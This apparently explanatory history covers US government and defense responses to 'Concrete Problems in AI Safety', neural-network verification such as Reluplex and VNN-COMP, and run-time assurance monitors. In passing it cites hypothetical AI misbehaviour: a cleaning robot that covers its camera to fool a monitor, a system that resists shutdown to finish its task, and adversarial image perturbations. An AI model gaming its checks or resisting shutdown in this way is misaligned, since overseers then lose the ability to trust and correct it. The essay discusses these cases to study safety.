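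"Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" said it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to build a self-driving car system that is correct by construction, so it recommended combining checks at design time with a backup at run time. Its example was Simplex, a design that pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, formally verified one.

The revised version cites *Concrete Problems* as a complementary view. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues had cited a 1999 paper co-written by Sastry on reachability analysis, a method for computing which states a system can get to. They cited it as a way to let a learning system improve its performance while ensuring that a cautious controller can always bring it back to safety.

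## The first response from government and defense scientists, 2016 to 2017

Days after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, its first author, Dario Amodei of Google, presented it at a workshop in Pittsburgh to an audience that included White House officials, managers of military and intelligence research, and engineers. Over the next seven months, scientists who worked for or advised the US government published three documents on the same problems. The scientists accepted that AI systems could cause accidents and that AI researchers could learn from safety engineers. Most were much less interested in machines that people might not be able to control.

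### Two days in Pittsburgh

The public workshop, on June 28, 2016, was the third of four on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted that year. William Scherlis, director of Carnegie Mellon University's Institute for Software Research, organized it. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) quoted him as seeing "a window of opportunity" to make safety part of AI engineering while its practices were still forming. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organizers asked how AI researchers, the people who apply AI, and the assurance community could work together.

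Some safety engineers heard in advance about the White House and Carnegie Mellon workshop on safe AI, for which Seshia and colleagues wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Petras (2016) forwarded the announcement to a system safety mailing list eleven days before the event, in *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 17 speakers after the welcome on the public day. It also lists a technical workshop the day before, at which Amodei spoke.

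One attendee, who worried about superintelligence, published detailed notes afterward but warned that they make superintelligence look more prominent than it was, because they leave out many of the more mundane discussions. Most talks were about making existing systems reliable, often in cars or health care, and participants repeatedly called for proper hazard analyses of AI systems.

Several speakers wanted protection against situations that designers had failed to foresee. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft suggested running several models together and looking at problems that appeared in any of them. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI president and FLI grantee, proposed giving a system more than one description of the same object, such as who owns it and what it is for. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* might then keep a stray cellphone because it belongs to someone, even if the robot's other description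 of the phone was wrong. He also recommended creative searches for flaws, though he noted that they cannot verify that a system is safe.

John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, sorted AI systems into those that describe, predict or explain. He thought the last kind, the hardest to build, would need transparent decisions and programs that reason with probabilities. When someone asked whether the country should develop AI "slow and secure" or "fast and risky," he answered that it should be fast and secure.

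Jason Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He named four requirements for AI systems: verification, validation, security and control. These closely match the four headings Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used for the FLI priorities, although nothing in the notes shows that he took them from there. He also asked for "auditability," which requires less than a full explanation of each decision. He said intelligence work often depends on rare, high-stakes cases with little data, where standard machine learning is weakest. He invited research proposals from anyone, including small studies that might take his agency "from disbelief to doubt." His colleague Robert Rahmer described a program to forecast cyberattacks.

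Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon compared AI failures with ordinary software bugs. Jeannette Wing of Microsoft wanted systems that could reason about continuous and discrete quantities together and about their own uncertainty. Sarah Loos of Google warned that proving an AI system safe can take enormous amounts of computing because the system can behave in so many ways.

The speakers in the last session, on systems and safety engineering, included Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the car-parts maker ZF. The attendee named none of the session's speakers in the notes, so the notes are poor evidence of how safety engineers received the agendas.

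### Two talks on similar dangers

Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke on the first day about what he called medium-term safety. He said even a slight mismatch between a system's values and human values could lead to a very bad outcome, and that a complex system might adopt intermediate goals of its own. He asked for better ways to tell causes from correlations and for verification methods that would still work on systems that modify themselves.

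The audience listened quietly, and nobody asked Mallah about his talk in the panel that followed. The attendee sensed that at least a few listeners had dismissed him as a superintelligence believer, but did not learn what most of them thought. A government contractor connected the talk with recent press coverage of superintelligence and was glad that the government wasn't worried about it.

Amodei spoke in the next session and discussed some of the same topics, including flawed objectives and reward hacking. He said that the public focused too much on machines with general intelligence, and he described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk." He thought it was too early to work on these concerns directly, and that anyone who wanted to should start with the safety of current systems.

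The attendee thought *Concrete Problems* was essentially similar to much of MIRI's work but had reached more mainstream researchers. That comparison is too simple, because MIRI's agenda was mostly mathematics about idealized agents, while *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments. But the two talks overlapped, and listeners seem to have thought only Mallah's was about superintelligence.

### The fear of one accident

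Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, gave a practical reason for concern about safety. He said AI could soon save many lives, but the public might overlook hundreds of lives saved and demand a freeze on research after a single accident. He mentioned a period of 12 to 24 months. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops in Europe, where he said a few health incidents had destroyed public trust and hidden the benefits. The attendee summed up the general aim as preventing accidents that would frighten the public and cut off funding, though the participants also cared about safety for its own sake.

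Events have not supported Moore's prediction. In March 2018, 21 months after the workshop, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests, but no general freeze on AI research followed.

Fear of publicity is also a poor guide to which hazards matter. The Pentagon's risk matrix ranks a mishap by its severity and probability. A diagnostic program that misses tumors without anyone noticing could kill more people than a car that crashes on television, but would do less damage to the field's reputation. People who mainly fear a public backlash also have a reason to avoid discussing loss of control, since the discussion may alarm the public.

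When one panel considered what the government should do, none of its members would say that the government should regulate AI designs. They preferred that it guide developers and set standards for certification. In aviation, certification standards are a way of regulating designs, because they work by letting a regulator ground an aircraft that fails them.

### The five problems reach the White House

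Felten, the White House official who had first suggested the workshop, also co-chaired the group that drafted the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The October report noted that several workshop speakers had cited *Concrete Problems*, and it reprinted the paper's summary of all five problems, including the examples of the vase and the wet mop.

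Immediately after that list, the council turned to safety engineering. It wrote that AI developers could learn from people who build bridges, aircraft and power plants how to verify and validate a system, argue a safety case, manage risk and explain that risk to others. It also applied the engineers' idea of assurance to AI in general, saying that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can reach justified confidence that it is safe and controllable.

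Because AI programs are so opaque, Moore had recommended at the workshop that developers gain that confidence by making a long list of bad outcomes and writing special tests for each. The council illustrated the need for such tests with a photo-captioning program that labeled some close-ups of dark-skinned people as gorillas, although its developers had found it accurate on a high percentage of photos in tests.

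A general test can miss such a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the program makes this mistake on one photo in 10,000, and only on close-ups of dark-skinned faces, which are 1% of all photos. A test on 1,000 random photos would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Within the close-ups, the error rate is one in 100, so a test on 1,000 of them would miss it less than once in 20,000 tries. This works only if someone thinks of testing those faces, so Moore's list can't cover failures that nobody has imagined.

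Recommendation 19 was for AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies to work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering." AAAI had called for a discipline of the same name in its response to the White House's request for public comments. Stephen Smith, who wrote that response, argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. He also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

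The recommendation gave no agency a task and left the two professions to organize their own cooperation. Another recommendation in the same report did give federal agencies a task, which was to verify and validate AI systems that help make consequential decisions about individuals.

### A research plan with a longer view

The National Science and Technology Council published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* the same month, setting priorities for federal research funding. The plan's fourth strategy, on safety and security, begins with four sources of difficulty. An AI system may work in surroundings too complex to test exhaustively. It may keep learning after delivery and become hard to predict. Its programmed goals may differ from those its designers intended, and its users may respond to it in ways that affect safety.

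The third difficulty is the problem of a wrong objective, which Amodei and colleagues had described. But the council credited the list as a whole to military engineers, citing a March 2015 briefing on the Defense Department's roadmap for autonomy, given 15 months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Just after the list, it named *Concrete Problems* and the FLI priorities as examples of the further research it wanted to fund.

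The council also described aerospace engineers using learning software to make other machines safer. In 2003, NASA's Ames Research Center developed a program that detected anomalies from data, because methods based on models of the equipment had proved inadequate. NASA used it to monitor the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing it with a C-130 transport plane and quickly saved ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. Such a monitor is easier to accept than a learned flight controller because it raises an alarm without flying the aircraft.

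Unlike the White House policy report, the plan has a subsection on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment." It is one paragraph long and deals with systems that might substantially rewrite their own software. The council asked for research on four topics:

- monitors that check whether a system's behavior still fits its designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
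- methods by which a system can infer what its users value;
- values that a system provably cannot lose when it modifies itself.

The first topic faces a problem that also appears earlier in the strategy. If the designers wrote down the wrong goal, a monitor that checks for that goal will approve the wrong behavior. For example, if the monitor checked only whether the cleaning robot's camera showed any mess, the robot could pass the check by covering the camera. Methods for learning values might help, which is a good reason to fund the topics together.

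The policy report and the research plan are compatible. In the policy report, the council advised that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy," but also recommended investing in research on more capable systems and how to manage them. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the policy report very promising.

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on technical questions. The Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it to explain recent progress in AI and what it meant for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do any intellectual task a person can. JASON published its report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, in January 2017.

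The Pentagon took one of its questions directly from the FLI campaign. Citing the institute's 2015 open letter, it asked JASON whether engineers could verify and validate AI agents, and secure and control them well enough to ensure that they do what people want. JASON replied that verification and validation of such agents was "at present, immature," and that the Pentagon could help turn AI into a true engineering discipline.

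Launchbury and Dietterich briefed JASON on June 27, 2016, the day before they spoke in Pittsburgh. Stuart Russell, the lead author of the FLI priorities, briefed it on July 6. JASON therefore heard from people close to the agendas, but it did not adopt their views on long-term risk. It wrote that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It cited no survey to support this, but it did cite a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat.

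JASON described the progress of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as revolutionary. But it judged such networks weak on what engineers call the "ilities," including reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. It warned that these weaknesses could keep the Pentagon from using the networks, especially in lethal systems.

JASON separated the program that runs a network from the numbers the network learns. Programmers can write the program using ordinary software engineering, if they make the effort. The network may learn millions or billions of numbers, whose values depend on the training data, the order of that data, and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job in different ways can do equally well on common cases but give different answers on rare ones. This is troubling for safety engineers because ordinary testing seldom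 reaches the rare cases.

JASON and the council both drew on Mary Shaw's 1990 article on software, which describes how engineering fields develop. In her account, a field starts as a craft, becomes a commercial practice, and matures when it acquires a scientific basis. The council hoped AI would follow that path. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and thought the nature of neural networks might make the last step intrinsically difficult.

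### A panda that becomes a gibbon

JASON based this doubt on geometry. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Mathematicians can treat the image as a single point in a space with three million dimensions. Nearly every point in that space is an image that looks like static. Photographs of animals lie on thin, intricately curved surfaces within the space, and a network has to divide it so that pandas fall on one side of a boundary and gibbons on the other.

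JASON argued that the real boundaries between categories are far too complicated to describe completely and that some small regions will always be mislabeled. People tend to imagine something simpler, like a sheet of paper divided into two neat regions.

Its example came from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues. A network correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then calculated which changes to the pixels would most quickly move the network away from that answer. They added the resulting pattern, which looks like colored noise, to the photograph at a weight of 0.007, too faint to make a visible difference. The network classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

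A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the three million numbers, and every weight has the same size, w. Changing each number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score adds 0.007 × 3,000,000 × w, or 21,000w. If the directions are random, most of their effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by only 0.007 × √3,000,000 × w, or about 12w. A real network is more complicated, but the same effect occurs when the changes are small.

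The calculation also implies that random noise of the same strength would be very unlikely to produce the error in the panda example, because someone has to choose the changes carefully. The example is therefore strong evidence that an enemy could fool a military network, but weaker evidence about how often the network would fail by accident. JASON discussed deliberate attacks and accidental failures together, but it was right that errors a company could tolerate in a commercial product might be intolerable in a weapon.

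JASON also concluded that nobody can know how a network will respond to all possible inputs. The same is true of most ordinary software, which has far too many possible inputs to test. Autopilot testers get around this by concentrating their tests where they know the autopilot's behavior should change. A network's designers have no list of such thresholds, so they don't know where to concentrate their tests. This is a more serious obstacle than the number of dimensions. It may still be possible to prove something about a limited set of inputs, or to constrain the network from outside.

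JASON favored the second approach. It suggested treating a neural network as one component of a larger system, supervised by other components that engineers could verify by established methods. This resembles the Simplex design that Seshia and colleagues had recommended, in which a simple module backs up a complex one.

### Advice for buyers and testers

JASON told the Pentagon to write error rates into its requirements for machine learning systems. It said an average error rate was not enough, because some errors do far more harm than others. It also said testers should go beyond checking the requirements and "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior" for weaknesses that nobody had predicted.

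JASON warned that a system that works 80% of the time may be good enough for a company, but that many military uses need it to work the other 20% of the time too. Its example was a convoy in which a person drives the first truck and the others follow automatically. This might work well on a highway, but the designers must also decide what happens when a traffic light changes halfway through the convoy, or when the driver takes a wrong turn and every truck has to back up.

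JASON saw retraining as one of the advantages of machine learning. Engineers had once built careful models of each target and coded the measurements by hand. Now they could collect new pictures and retrain the program, and JASON wanted military systems that were easy to upgrade in this way. But retraining may change any of the learned numbers, so test results for the old version provide only limited support for the new one. An owner who updates a system often therefore has to repeat more of the testing.

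### Were accidents and long-term control separate problems?

Government advisers gave several reasons for concentrating on accidents and setting long-term control aside, the simplest being that general AI was far off. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. JASON saw no sign of a revolution in general AI and advised the Pentagon to keep its investment in the field modest. That judgment looks poor in hindsight, because within a decade general-purpose models built on deep learning were writing software, proving theorems and carrying out long tasks on their own.

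JASON described a street scene with an accordion player and wrote that no machine of the day could discuss whether a passerby would put money in the player's tip bag. It added that a large enough record of human activities might make this possible without a breakthrough in general intelligence.

Even in 2016, the evidence that human-level AI was a long way off was mixed. In its own report, the council cited a survey, which MIRI quoted, in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. In its submission to the White House, MIRI argued that it was prudent to begin technical work because nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come and useful work was already available. This reasoning holds even if general AI is not close, as long as the research might take longer than the warning period before it arrives.

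JASON's other reason was that general AI would be different in kind, and it wrote that today's autonomous weapons were "not even a small step" toward autonomy in the sense of setting independent goals. But the agendas did not depend on machines that choose their own goals. The cleaning robot covers its camera because of the reward its designers gave it, and the system in the FLI document resists being switched off so that it can finish an assigned task. JASON had answered a fear, common in the press, about machines with a will of their own, but did not address the problem of a capable machine that pursues a badly written objective.

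The council argued more convincingly that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the long-term fears were justified, and that addressing today's security, privacy and safety risks was the best preparation for larger ones. This agrees with Amodei's view of long-term risk as an extreme form of accident risk, and it is plausible for some problems. In a response that MIRI excerpted, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four topics that researchers could start on immediately. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also in *Concrete Problems*. X, the research company formerly called Google X, endorsed all five of the paper's problems as the right technical challenges for making products safer.

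The argument is weaker on methods. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote in his response that researchers had advanced machine learning by building something and seeing what happened. He thought this was useful at present but unacceptable for machines more intelligent than people, where developers would need a theory before they began testing. Practice on weaker systems may also mislead developers, as with the cleaning robot that passes its tests only because it has not discovered the camera trick.

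Critch's view on this point was closer to aviation practice than those of most machine learning researchers. Aircraft engineers analyze a design for catastrophic failures before its first flight, and they require more evidence when more lives are at stake. MIRI, however, had no design to analyze. This was a fair reason for safety engineers to start with existing systems, but it does not show that the later problem was imaginary.

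Industry opinion also varied more than JASON's phrase suggested. Manuel Beltran of Boeing told the White House that the benefits of narrow AI were self-evident, while general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences." The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding, saying that AI operates within the limits people set. MIRI chose these excerpts from many responses, so they do not measure how common each view was. Goodfellow, whose panda example JASON had used to show the weakness of neural networks, was then at OpenAI. He wrote that AI systems would eventually need to understand their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers start on the problem early.

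## Verifying and limiting learned controllers, from 2017

In January 2017, JASON advised the Pentagon to supervise neural networks from outside, because nobody could know how a network would respond to every possible input. The next month, five Stanford researchers published a program that could sometimes determine this for a small network. Aerospace and defense researchers have pursued both approaches since then. Some prove facts about the network itself, while others use run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to leave a safe region.

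### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested the program of that name on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which they worried was too large for certified aircraft computers. They trained neural networks of less than three megabytes as a possible replacement.

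The system uses seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous instruction. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the last two quantities, so each network takes only the other five as inputs. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers.

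Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and angles vary continuously, so a network could still give a bad instruction between two tested points. Reluplex checks whole regions of inputs instead. The user specifies a region and an output that should never occur there, such as "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The program then searches the region for an input that produces that output. The search can end with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network, or with a proof that no such input exists in the region.

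The search is hard because each node has two possible cases. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not, a rule called a ReLU and written max(0, x). If engineers knew which case applied at every node, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

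A network with two nodes shows how splitting into cases works. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, one node computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each node can reach 1 on its own, so adding the two limits gives only a bound of 2. The engineer can prove the tighter bound by splitting on whether the first node's output is positive. If x is positive, the second node gives zero and the output is x. Otherwise, the first node gives zero and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

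Reluplex delays such splits as long as possible. It starts with trial values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrated this on much the same two-node network by asking whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The program sets the output to 0.5, then adjusts the first node and the input until all the values agree, and so finds such an input without splitting. By default, it splits on a node only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values of other nodes, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes settled the rest.

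They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, and none took longer than 93 seconds. The best of the others answered three. They then tried to prove ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
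| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
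| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left," the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The last false result was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of the second property acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. In those cases the requirement needed correcting rather than the network.

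Reluplex has several limits. Checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Near one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changing each input by up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1. It also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed. A proof about the advice also does not show that aircraft following it will avoid a collision. André Platzer and others had earlier studied the lookup-table version and identified regions where no collision can occur, and Katz and colleagues hoped to combine their method with that work.

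Eight months earlier, Amodei and colleagues had written that formal verification of modern machine learning was often not feasible. Reluplex is more an exception to that judgment than a refutation of it. The networks were tiny, and their inputs were named physical quantities, so "directly ahead" could be defined as a range of angles. As Seshia and colleagues had pointed out, nobody can define a pedestrian that way for a network that takes camera images as input. In 2018 Haugh and colleagues told the Pentagon that formal methods handled only systems of limited size, could not establish every property a user wants, and produced proofs that any later change to the system might invalidate.

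### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Newer tools mostly work in the opposite order from Reluplex, starting with rough bounds like the 2 in the two-node example. These bounds are quick to compute and the true values never fall outside them, so if they are tight enough, the proof is finished. If they aren't, the tool splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can compute bounds for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

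An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The ACAS Xu properties are now one of the smaller exercises, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each, although some of the original checks had run for days. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, 1,982 with proofs and the rest with counterexamples.

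The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a question about that network might concern only a change to a single pixel of one photograph. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports tests of α,β-CROWN on image networks with 14 to 32 million adjustable numbers. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind language models. Those in the question set devoted to transformers had at most 76,000 adjustable numbers, because the designers had shrunk them to make verification easier.

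Six image networks that their developers had trained to be easy to verify give a better measure of the limits. One of them classified 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in the value of each pixel. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 such checks ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The proofs also cover only small changes to particular photographs, so they do not apply to a new photograph of the same object taken from the other side.

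Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The number of such cases ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an unfinished prototype. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers call it "vibe-coded," meaning that AI wrote the code. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would help an engineer who has to defend the result to a regulator.

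### A monitor and a backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial that opens with the rescue of an F-16 in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system that the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial starts with this rescue because the same design can limit a neural network. The system responds to where the aircraft is heading, regardless of the cause.

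One version of the idea is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute described in a 1996 report. Seshia and colleagues later recommended it for self-driving cars. It is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex. In the Simplex architecture, a primary controller does the job as well as it can, but may be too complicated to verify. A backup controller does the job less well but keeps the system safe. A monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's next command would produce. If that state is inside a known safe set, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

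The difficult part is choosing the safe set. Suppose a learned controller is driving a car toward a wall at 20 m/s, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s every second. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, so the monitor must intervene by the time the gap falls to 40 m to prevent a crash. If the sensors, computer and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 m, so the monitor must act by 50 m.

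Engineers can express this with a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For the car, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the gap left after allowing for delay. The general rule, which control engineers call a barrier condition, is that h must not be falling when it reaches zero. If the state x changes at a rate F(x, u) under the command u, the condition is

∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) = 0.

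When the car brakes at a rate b, h changes at the rate −v + vb/a. Full braking makes this rate zero, because the gap and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate. Braking half as hard makes it −10 m/s, so the car leaves the safe set at once. Mathematicians have known since 1942 that, under mild assumptions, a system can never leave the set if h does not decrease anywhere on the set's edge.

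Some monitors switch to full braking at the last moment, as Simplex does. Others, known as active set-invariance filters, change the primary controller's command only as much as the barrier condition requires. Engineers often cannot work out the safe set for a complicated machine in advance, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver several times a second and let the primary continue only while the simulated maneuver ends somewhere safe. An airplane cannot stop as a car can, so its maneuver might end in a circle that it can keep flying.

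Hobbs and colleagues pointed out that the monitor's proof does not get harder as the primary controller gets more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the primary. This removes much of the difficulty of retraining a network. It also explains the Pentagon's interest in the approach. The Pentagon's August 2018 roadmap for unmanned systems recommended that, for the most complex autonomous systems, the burden of analysis and testing be moved to a simpler run-time mechanism.

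The proof still depends on the model of the machine. If the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road and acts at 40 m will let the car hit the wall at about 12.6 m/s. Designers can assume the worst braking they expect, but the monitor will then intervene more often when there is no danger. Haugh and colleagues warned that a monitor in a military system may also have to catch a system that is misreading its surroundings, which is much harder than detecting that it is too close to something. They added that an enemy who knows what triggers the backup could trigger it on purpose.

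### Do controllers come to depend on the monitor?

A monitor can also help with safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, by blocking dangerous actions during training. But a controller trained only with a monitor may never learn to act safely without one.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to see what each part contributes. Nathaniel Hamilton, the lead author, was at Vanderbilt University, and the team included Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped fund the work. The team had reason to be careful, because when they reran the code from earlier papers on safe reinforcement learning and made the comparisons fair, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

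They trained 880 controllers on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit rises with distance, to about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The team used two learning algorithms and four kinds of monitor. Some controllers trained without a monitor and others with one, and some of the latter lost points whenever the monitor intervened. The team trained each combination ten times from different random starting points, then tested every controller both with and without the monitor.

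Hamilton and colleagues concluded that controllers sometimes become dependent. These are the docking results for one learning algorithm (PPO) and a Simplex monitor that simulates its backup:

| Task | Points lost when the monitor intervenes? | Docked with monitor on | Docked with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
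| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Chance played a large part, since only some of the ten controllers became dependent in the groups that showed dependence. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Another training method, which recorded the monitor's corrected command as if the controller had chosen it, did much worse. On the pendulum task, controllers trained this way with the same algorithm lasted the full 200 steps with the monitor on but averaged only 65 with it off.

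A controller can also dock often and still behave unsafely. The team trained controllers with a Simplex monitor that used a precomputed safe set, then switched the monitor off. Controllers trained without a penalty still docked 83% of the time, but they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. Those trained with the penalty docked 89% of the time and broke the limits about once per attempt.

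A dependent controller reduces two layers of protection to one, because it is safe only as long as its monitor works. Suppose a monitor fails on one flight in 10,000. If the controller needs the monitor to intervene on one flight in 100, and the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens about once in a million flights. If the controller has learned to push against the limit on every flight, an accident happens once in 10,000 flights.

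The controllers that most consistently did best had trained without a monitor and lost points for unsafe behavior. Hamilton and colleagues recommended a monitor with a penalty when the training itself has to be safe. That is sensible advice, since a crash on a test range, unlike one in a simulator, may kill someone. But three simple simulated tasks are weak evidence about aircraft. A later simulation study, *Learning When to Act* (2026), reports a larger benefit from the monitor. Its controllers had to keep machines stable while sending commands as seldom as possible. Removing the monitor and its penalty cut the average time between commands on one balancing task from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds.

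Learned controllers have also flown real aircraft. In September 2023, under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over. A pilot can notice dangers that nobody programmed a monitor to detect, but can also pass out in a hard turn, as the student in Arizona did.

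### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA tried to combine proofs, monitors and safety arguments in a single program, Assured Autonomy. DARPA (2017) announced the program on August 16, 2017, a day after its manager, Sandeep Neema, briefed prospective bidders. In his slides, *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) quoted a RAND Corporation estimate that conventional testing of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. He wrote that engineers could give assurance for a braking system that passes a driver's command to the brakes electronically, but not yet for one that uses a trained network to spot obstacles and brakes by itself.

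Existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it goes into service. The program aimed for "continual assurance," which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page defines as provisional assurance from the designers that is then monitored, updated and evaluated while the system operates. The main new tool was the dynamic assurance case, a kind of safety case in which much of the evidence is conditional and monitors check whether the conditions still hold.

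Neema's sample platform was an unmanned ship that must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Suppose its designers have shown that its vision network recognizes other vessels reliably when visibility is above one kilometer. That result supports the claim that the ship will give way when it should, but only in that visibility. If fog comes in, a monitor reports that the condition has failed, the claim loses its support, and the ship slows down or calls for a person. The Nimrod's safety case had no such link to the aircraft's actual condition. But a dynamic case tracks only the conditions that somebody has listed, and the people who wrote the Nimrod's case had missed the hot pipe altogether.

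Neema also gave illustrative targets for a program of about four years. Monitoring would eventually use no more than 10% of the system's computing resources, and the number of physical trials would fall from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. By the 3/n rule, even 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Nearly all of the confidence would therefore have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, which makes errors in the models much more serious.

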